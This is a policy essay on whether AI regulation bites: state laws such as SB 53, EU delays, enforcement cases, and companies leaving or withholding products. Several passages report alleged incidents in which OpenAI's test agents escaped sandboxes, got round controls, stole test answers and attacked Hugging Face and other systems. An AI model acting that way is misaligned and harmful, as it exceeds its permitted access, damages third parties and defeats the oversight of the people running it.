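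New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, so neither has an enforcement record. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes both laws, along with California's, as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York is stricter about how quickly developers must report critical incidents. They have 72 hours, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

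### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute about SB 53 began about six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which SB 53 obliges the company to follow. The framework calls for special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

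OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It also said its tests and experts had found no such autonomy. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

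A court might well accept OpenAI's reading, but the dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a rule that the regulated company wrote. OpenAI published its interpretation of the framework in the safety report released with the model, when it already had a product to sell. SB 53 would also have allowed it to rewrite the framework first. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law demands so little.

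In September the Midas Project made a second accusation, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its new Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This accusation should be easier to settle than the first, because it is simpler to establish whether a company has published a document than whether a model is autonomous enough to need a safeguard.

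### A hack below the threshold

California said that the July attack on Hugging Face, the best-known AI incident of SB 53's first year, did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law's definitions, the loss of control seems not to have qualified because OpenAI's agents stole the answers to a test but injured nobody. The agents also got round OpenAI's controls, but deceptive behaviour counts only if it materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

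OpenAI reported the same attack to the European Commission under the AI Act. California's legislature had set the threshold for a reportable incident too high to cover it. OpenAI's agents were equally useful in California and Europe, so usefulness cannot explain the difference. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom was wrong to choose that bill over the broader one he vetoed in 2024.

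### The lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta could use other laws. His office announced a formal investigation of the attack in September, and on 30 September he served a subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, four months after the attack.

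The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could break out of, and removed safeguards it builds into its public products. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure sandboxes. The state says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that agents had also broken into databases of widely used code, a foreign government's health records and OpenAI's internal systems.

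No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

Bonta disputes the claim that OpenAI cooperated. In his complaint, he says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If he is right, a binding demand did not get the company to hand over the information, and the state had to go to court. But companies usually negotiate over what a subpoena requires them to produce, so a partial answer after a few weeks doesn't prove defiance.

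The complaint also mentions that OpenAI voluntarily paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September and ended it on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). No public order required the pause.

### Why Bonta's choice of law matters

Bonta could have based his case on SB 53, on general consumer protection law or on an agreement that OpenAI made with him in 2025. The title page of the complaint cites two laws. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is a section of the Civil Code that lets public authorities end a public nuisance. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a passage in which the state says it is suing to enforce "California's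 consumer protection laws" and to end the nuisance.

California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business, rather than SB 53's maximum of $1 million. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because breaking another law can count as an unlawful business practice. Bonta alleges, among other things, that OpenAI neglected the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, the kind of failure SB 53 was written to punish.

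The total would depend on how a court counts violations. Counting each of 80 losses of control as one violation would produce $400,000. The state also attributes about 17,600 hostile actions to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and counting each of those would produce $88 million. Neither figure would hurt a company of OpenAI's size much. The state's other requests could be more expensive. It wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations, and it wants an injunction that could restrict how the company tests its models.

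OpenAI accepted the 2025 agreement so that its corporate restructuring could go ahead. Bonta had investigated the restructuring plan for a year and a half, and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says he secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". The agreement was binding and required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico. A suit based on that agreement would have been weak evidence about AI regulation in general, because no other developer signed it.

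Consumer protection and nuisance law apply to every company that does business in California. Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, reports that Bonta said in September that his office was also looking "very closely" at Anthropic. Other states have similar laws. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a letter from 15 states, including Texas, Florida and Utah, that cited consumer protection and data privacy statutes. The states demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it could show that the testing was safe. The letter is not an order, but it shows that a state can threaten a developer without a frontier AI law.

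General laws are also harder for one industry to weaken. AI companies can lobby over the wording of a bill that affects only them, but to repeal the Unfair Competition Law they would have to argue for lifting its limits on dishonest businesses throughout the state. This is a problem for the usefulness argument, according to which money eventually weakens any restriction.

The two claims against OpenAI would affect developers differently. Under the deception claim, a company would be liable for not doing what it promised, so a developer could protect itself by promising less. The nuisance claim does not depend on promises, and if it succeeds, a court could order OpenAI to contain its test models properly. Isolation would then be a legal duty rather than a choice for at least one company.

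General laws have drawbacks too. They don't specify in advance how strong a developer's sandbox must be, and courts may take a long time to decide. For example, local governments in California began a nuisance case against makers of lead paint in 2000, and it was 2019 before the companies agreed to pay $305 million.

### Orders to stop

California got a much faster result from another AI company, Waymo. In November 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo's driverless cars off California freeways, effective immediately, after a series of traffic violations. Lansing reports that Waymo cooperated and also pulled its cars off highways in its other markets, which it didn't have to do, even though the restriction hurt its airport service and its expansion into suburbs.

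The transport journalist Andrew Hawkins attributes this partly to Waymo's plans to expand to London and Japan, where a reputation for safety would be valuable. So the prospect of future business gave the company a reason to obey. Waymo also needs regulators' permission to put cars on the road, whereas OpenAI needed no licence to test its agents.

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, used a comparable power against ChatGPT. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, with immediate effect. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, did not properly inform people and did not check users' ages. Under the GDPR, the company risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day. It then published more information about how it used data,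 gave Europeans a form for objecting to training on their data and asked Italian users to confirm their age. The service returned on 28 April.

The fine that followed was less effective. In December 2024, about 21 months after the order, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and told it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, calling the fine disproportionate and saying it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period. A court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026.

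Both Italian measures concerned much the same conduct by the same company. The order worked quickly because OpenAI could not lawfully serve Italian users until it satisfied the regulator, whereas it could keep selling ChatGPT while it fought the fine. But OpenAI's changes were cheap and left the chatbot as capable as before. If the Garante had demanded that ChatGPT stay offline permanently or lose its best features, OpenAI might have gone to court in 2023 instead of complying.

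### Permission before release in China

China requires some developers to get clearance before they launch. Its generative AI rules, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require providers of services that are open to the public and could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The authorities can order corrections or suspend a service, and can also impose penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

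Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but kept it in limited testing until it had approval. It opened the service to everyone on 31 August, more than five months later, while ChatGPT was spreading abroad. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, counted 302 registered generative AI services by the end of 2024.

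Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content, some visible to users and some hidden in the file's data. Large platforms, including WeChat and Douyin, had introduced labelling tools by then. Smaller operators have complied less reliably with AI rules in general. In a spring 2025 campaign, before the labelling rule took effect, the regulator reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and chatbots.

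China's record shows that a country can make AI developers wait for permission. It is a poor guide to what would happen in a democracy, because Chinese companies depend on the state's goodwill for far more than getting a licence or avoiding a fine, and they have little chance of defeating a regulator in court. The rules also mainly control information. A registered chatbot may be as capable and as well connected as its makers like, provided that it meets the government's content requirements.

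### South Korea's year without fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI or with AI used for high-stakes decisions, and must label certain generated content. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, to give companies time to prepare.

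South Korea's maximum fine of $20,000 is too small to deter a profitable violation by itself, but the government can also order a company to correct a violation, and large companies may care more about their reputation than about the money. The grace period is a mixed sign because it delays any test of the law but leaves the duties in force. The EU, by contrast, postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

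### Hiring algorithms in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 has the clearest measurements of compliance. Since July 2023, employers that use an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote have needed an independent audit of it for race and sex bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. Fines are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

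For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers about six months after enforcement began. They found audits from 18 employers, or 4.6 percent, and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law does not apply or is ignoring it.

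The city did little to check compliance. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller's office reported that the city department responsible for enforcement had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

A bias audit costs money but takes away very little of hiring software's value, so the usefulness argument does not explain why employers neglected their duty to get one. Weak fines, a definition that employers could apply to themselves and a regulator that waited for complaints explain it much better.

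### Which features went with obedience?

Companies obeyed most readily when an authority could stop a product and could easily see whether the product was still running.

| Rule | Could the authority stop the activity? | How visible was a violation? | What companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's freeway order | Yes, immediately | Anyone could see the cars | Waymo withdrew them |
| Italy's order on ChatGPT | Yes, immediately | Anyone could try the website | OpenAI blocked it within about a day |
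| China's registration rule | Yes, before or after launch | Easy to see for a large public chatbot | Baidu waited for approval |
| Italy's fine | The fine alone did not | The regulator had to build a case | OpenAI appealed and won |
| SB 53 | Its main sanction is a fine | Often known only to the developer | OpenAI disputes two alleged violations |
| New York City's hiring law | The city relied on small fines | Usually known only to the employer | 18 of 391 employers published audits |

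The two features mostly occur together in these cases, and there are too few cases to separate them. The cases also differ in how burdensome compliance was. Italy asked for notices and forms, while California barred Waymo from roads it wanted to use. The Waymo order is therefore the best evidence in the table that a company will accept a restriction that makes its AI less useful. But the order was only weeks old at the end of November, and Waymo expected to return to the freeways.

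A legislature could give an AI regulator the power to halt testing, as California's Department of Motor Vehicles halted freeway driving, but AI incidents would be harder to notice than dangerous driving. Videos of a speeding driverless car reach other people's phones within hours, while OpenAI says it learned of its agents' attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. To know when to halt testing, a regulator would need its own access to developers' test systems, or much better monitoring by the developers.

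## Can usefulness defeat a law without anyone breaking it?

A company that dislikes a rule on AI can oppose it legally by asking a governor to veto the bill, legislators to weaken the text, or a higher level of government to cancel the rule. It can also ask for more time to comply. If officials agree, the company's product stays as useful and profitable as before without the company breaking the law, so a count of violations and fines would not include these cases.

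Undoing a law is slower and more public than ending AI isolation was. Anthropic decided on its own to connect its chatbot to the web, whereas officials have to vote or sign something, usually after months in which other people can object, sometimes successfully.

### California's veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have made developers of the largest models write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and undergo an independent audit every year. According to Bustamante's note in the legal newsletter IRIS, the Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 in August, and the Senate then approved the amended version 30 to 9.

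Wiener had weakened the bill before the last two votes. Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the state could no longer seek civil penalties for careless practices alone, only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, Anthropic had asked for that change. Wiener also dropped a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. A few amendments made the bill stricter, including one that added penalties for auditors who knowingly misreport. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quotes Wiener as saying he had "addressed core concerns from industry leaders".

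Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September despite the concessions. The San Francisco Public Press reports that 165 companies and organisations had registered their opposition. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought it wrong to apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

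The objection about size is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later. That law also covers only models trained with enormous computing power, and most of its duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue. He was probably willing to accept a rule for the biggest developers once it required less of them. In his veto message, he also mentioned that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". He was evidently thinking about commercial value, but this doesn't prove that lobbying decided the veto.

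### What the replacement left out

*California’s SB 53* (2025), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists the main provisions of SB 1047 that SB 53 leaves out. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* adds that SB 53 does not make developers liable for harm their models cause.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Safety protocol and full shutdown capability | No such duty |
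| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of computing power, 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Harm done by a model | Developer could be liable | No new liability |

If the computing power for a model cost $200 million, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

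Legislators also narrowed SB 53 before passing it, "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers and took whistleblower protection away from contractors. The July draft would have made companies report stolen model weights if the theft could lead to safety risks, but the final law requires them to report a theft only if somebody dies or is injured.

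It is less clear who asked for each change. A spokesperson for Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that the discussions involved the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, but his staff would not say who made individual edits. The bargaining behind a legislature's public decisions may therefore be nearly as private as a company's decision to connect its chatbot to the web.

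New York's RAISE Act at first looked more resistant. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But New York's governor can negotiate changes when signing a bill, and the law that takes effect in January 2027 caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. Both states ended up with a tenth of the fine their legislators had proposed, but also with their first law on frontier AI.

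### Europe's delay

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used by employers to rank job applicants or by border guards. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys.

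The official explanation is practical. A company that follows an approved technical standard can presume it complies with the Act, but the standards were late, and so were the national bodies that would check compliance. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes a "heavier than expected" burden on companies to these delays. Officials also had economic aims. In EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the Omnibus's final adoption, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna called it a step towards "a more competitive European Union".

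Companies had lobbied for the delay. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, compare the proposal with the industry's position papers in *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026). The trade associations CCIA and DigitalEurope asked for at least 12 months between the publication of standards or guidance and the start of the rules. Meta wanted to pause the whole Act so that Europe would not fall behind in "the global AI race". The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *EU announces major digital and data simplification package* that the European Commission had publicly ruled out a delay before it proposed one in November 2025. It attributes the reversal to intense lobbying and perceived pressure from the Trump administration. The campaign group Liberties says that the Danish and German governments also pressed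 for the delay.

Both explanations are probably correct. The standards really were missing, which gave companies a respectable argument for something they wanted anyway. What they failed to get helps to separate the two causes:

- Meta did not get its general pause, and the duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.
- DigitalEurope wanted to abolish the registration of AI systems, and the Commission proposed to drop it for systems whose makers judge them not to be high-risk. The final law simplified this registration but kept it.
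- The Commission proposed giving existing generative AI systems until February 2027 to start marking their output as AI-generated. Parliament and the member states brought the deadline forward to 2 December 2026.

The request most closely tied to the missing standards succeeded, while several broader ones failed. That supports the official account, though not completely, because the Omnibus also softened a duty that already applied. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Legislators said the old duty was too burdensome, particularly for small firms.

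December 2027 will be a better test. If the standards are ready by then and legislators postpone the high-risk rules again, the official explanation will be much harder to believe.

### A ban in the same law

The Omnibus also made the AI Act stricter. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The maximum fine is the same as for the Act's earlier bans. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, led the push for the ban on intimate images, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*.

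Apps built to undress people in photographs presumably earn the leading AI developers very little, so banning them was politically easy. But the ban also covers general image generators. A company breaks it if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such pictures with its system and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. Companies that sell popular image tools will have to spend money on filters and on responding to reports of misuse, and some users will still get around the filters. The European Parliament approved the package containing both the delay and the ban in a final vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* (2026).

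### Washington against the states

The US Congress can *pre-empt* state laws, or override them with a federal law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace them. Supporters argued that companies could not cope with 50 different sets of rules and that the confusion would help China.

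On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion there, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Later that year Republican leaders tried to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill and failed again.

President Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws and asked officials to draft a pre-emption bill. But a president cannot set aside a state law without Congress or a court.

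States kept regulating AI despite the order. SB 53 took effect three weeks later and was still in force in December 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act within days of the order, and Illinois adopted its own law in 2026.

Federal pre-emption of state laws remained a threat, however. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups in urging Senate leaders not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal standards. By early December, the three most serious bills on frontier AI all preserved stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this "a remarkable shift in what’s politically acceptable".

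### New bills after the break-ins

The incidents of summer 2026 changed what members of Congress were willing to propose. In mid-September, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed three Senate proposals, including one from Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, but none had a timetable for a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor.

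The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare go further than anything California enacted. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test models | How strict it is |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding safety standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
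| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release of an advanced model without approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Several ideas that California dropped have come back. Kennedy's bill revives the kill switch, and the SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Hashim and colleagues also report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The administration now wants the audits that California deleted, although the president earlier tried to stop states from regulating AI.

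None of these bills is law. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and it has just one. Bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. Companies are also offering milder alternatives. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's leaked draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act.

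### Steady erosion or swings?

AI rules have mostly ended up weaker than legislators first proposed. SB 1047 became SB 53, New York cut its fines, and Europe postponed its high-risk duties. The rules are still stricter almost everywhere than they were in 2023. In these cases, legislators weakened proposals and postponed duties that had not begun, but the AI literacy duty was the only one they softened after it took effect. If AI laws were steadily eroding, we would expect legislators to have softened more duties already in effect.

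Swings driven by events fit the record better, and much depends on timing. The EU adopted the Omnibus on 8 July 2026, eight days before Hugging Face reported the break-in. Legislators might still have approved the delay in September, since the missing standards that prompted it had nothing to do with escaped agents, but they would have found it harder to defend.

So far, though, the pressure to weaken rules has had more effect than the alarm over the break-ins. The pressure produced a veto, two narrower state laws and a postponement, all of them final decisions, while the alarm has produced mainly bills, letters and a White House deadline. Public alarm may fade before Congress votes, whereas companies employ lobbyists permanently. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would not apply for 18 months, which would give companies time to ask for a delay, as they did in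 Europe.

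## Can developers escape a national restriction?

A company that cannot get a law weakened may still be able to avoid it, for example by moving abroad or not selling in the country concerned, which is called *jurisdictional arbitrage*. AI companies have often kept products out of a strict market and have occasionally threatened to leave one, but no leading developer appears to have moved to another country to escape an AI law. Other people can also evade restrictions without the developer's involvement, since users can disguise their location and smugglers can carry chips across borders.

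### What ties a law to a place

A legislature can connect an AI rule to its territory in four main ways.

| The rule applies because of | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|
| Where the company is | Move the company |
| Where it trains the model | Train in another country |
| Where it sells the model | Stay out of that market |
| Where the model's effects fall | Difficult, although a company with no local business may be able to ignore the penalty |

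A national restriction can be weak if it applies only to training done inside the country, as British copyright law shows. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, a London company, for training an image generator on Getty's pictures. Getty dropped that part of its case in 2025 because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

Whether the EU AI Act covers a company depends mainly on where the company sells. Article 2 covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and some AI systems from elsewhere if people use their output in the EU. An American developer therefore cannot escape the Act by moving its headquarters or data centres. It can avoid the Act by not selling in Europe, by selling only for military or national security purposes or, if the lawyers who read the testing exemption broadly are right, by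 keeping a model in its own laboratory.

SB 53 has no territorial clause. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) places its duties on anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" above a certain size. A court would probably still want some link to California, such as an office or customers, but a developer that moved to Texas and kept selling to Californians could not count on escaping the law. Keeping a model in-house would not help much either, because SB 53's duties also cover models that a developer uses only internally. In unusual cases, a federal contract could free a developer from some duties, because the law does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with such a contract.

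New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. To escape the law, a developer would have to stop serving customers in New York as well as close its offices there.

### Threats to leave

In May 2023, Sam Altman told journalists that the draft AI Act would overregulate companies like his and that ChatGPT might pull out of Europe. Within two days, DW (2023) reported that OpenAI had "no plans to leave".

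OpenAI's leaders later discussed leaving California (The Decoder, *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*). The dispute was about the company's restructuring, not SB 53, and a spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to move. OpenAI stayed, and its 2025 agreement with the attorney general included a commitment to remain in the state. By August 2026 it was asking California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

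Companies sometimes carry out such threats. Elon Musk moved the headquarters of X and SpaceX from California to Texas after objecting in 2024 to a state law about schoolchildren's gender identity. A company that never leaves can also benefit from threatening to, if legislators soften a bill to keep it in the state or country. But moving a headquarters within one country is fairly easy, and X still has to obey California law when it deals with Californians.

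Moving a frontier developer abroad would be much harder, because its staff, data centres and chips would have to go too. Anthropic had a strong reason to consider moving in 2026 but did not do so. In March, after the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* discussed whether an American ally could attract it. After the June export controls on two of the company's models, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to the European Commission proposing that the EU find a way to host the company (The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026)). The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* called the idea unrealistic, partly because the Trump administration would probably retaliate.

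Manus, a smaller company that makes an AI agent, did move its headquarters and key staff from Beijing to Singapore in mid-2025, but the Chinese government still pursued it. Fintech News Singapore describes the move as part of a trend among Chinese start-ups seeking foreign capital and some distance from Chinese regulators. Caixin Global (2026) also mentions American pressure. That December, Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion, and by March around 100 employees had moved into Meta's Singapore offices.

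China prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus in April 2026 and told the parties to undo it (Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026)). A lawyer quoted by Caixin Global said Manus's move to Singapore was itself one of the reasons regulators got involved. By September Manus was independent again under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

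Manus was not fleeing a safety law. It had little hardware to move because it built its agent largely on other companies' models, yet relocating did not protect the deal. Governments that regard AI companies as national assets have a strong motive to stop them from leaving, so relocating is a less promising way to escape AI rules than, say, corporate taxes.

### Withholding a product

Apple announced in June 2024 that it would withhold a set of AI features called Apple Intelligence from the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to work with rivals' products, and said complying could endanger users' privacy. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after they reached American ones.

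A month after Apple's announcement, Meta said it would not release in the EU its next Llama models that handled both images and text, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main difficulty was with privacy law, since the Irish regulator had asked it to pause training on Europeans' posts. Meta launched its chatbot in the EU in March 2025, about 18 months after the American launch, and at first it handled only text.

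Neither company was mainly avoiding the AI Act, and both eventually launched at least part of what they had withheld. Their decisions still show that a company will sometimes give up European revenue for months when it dislikes a rule or does not know what the rule requires. A company may also hope that disappointed customers will complain to their governments.

Whether a developer can defeat a law by withholding its product from a country depends on the law's purpose. If a European law is meant to protect Europeans' privacy and Meta keeps its model out of Europe, the law has achieved its purpose, although Europeans lose the product. But a rule against AI that could cause a worldwide disaster achieves very little if the developer releases the same model everywhere else. Nearly all the clear examples of withheld products involve privacy or competition, so they are a poor guide to whether countries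 can control dangers that cross borders.

### Disguised users and copied models

When OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023, some Italians quickly found ways around it. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of censorship-evasion tools rose. Programmers are better than most people at disguising their location, so their recovery overstates how easily the public could evade the block. It suggests that the people who find a product most useful will be the first to get around a ban.

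Companies can do the same thing on a larger scale. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, but in February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said they were using the answers for *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic supports strict controls on China, so it had a reason to publicise this. If the figures are right, a country-wide block failed to keep out competitors it was meant to exclude.

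Distillation also weakens laws that define dangerous models by the computing power used to train them, because a developer can copy some of a large model's ability into one that takes less computing power to train. New York's law, as signed in December 2025, covered certain distilled models. SB 53 has no equivalent provision, according to DLA Piper's *The RAISE Act* (2025).

A regulator can still fine a developer that has published its model's weights, but a withdrawal order will not delete copies that others have already downloaded. The Next Web reports that developers ranked Moonshot's open model Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, above the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models on a blind coding leaderboard.

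Schneier concludes from models like this that national controls are futile, because most do not affect software that people run on their own machines. That goes too far for the largest models. Even if each of Kimi K3's parameters took up only half a byte, the weights would fill 1.4 terabytes, or the memory of 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Most people would have to use the model through a company with a data centre, and a government can regulate that company. Schneier's argument is much stronger for small models, and for criminals or foreign states that can afford the hardware.

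### The Brussels effect

A strict rule may also spread beyond the country that made it. The EU market is so large that companies sometimes apply EU rules everywhere to avoid making two versions of a product. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) called this a *de facto* Brussels effect, and called the effect *de jure* when other governments copy EU law. It cited the GDPR as an example of both and predicted both for parts of the AI Act. It also predicted that the EU would have more influence than the US or China.

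A rule is most likely to spread beyond its jurisdiction if making separate versions of the product would be expensive. An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that farmers can build separate pens for the pigs they sell in California, but a developer cannot feasibly train one frontier model for California and another for the rest of America. An essay in the Harvard Law Review replies that modern platforms can adapt their services to each jurisdiction. The first argument holds for limits on training, which would affect every copy of a model, and the second for rules about features, which a company can switch off in one market, as TikTok did with its rewards in the EU.

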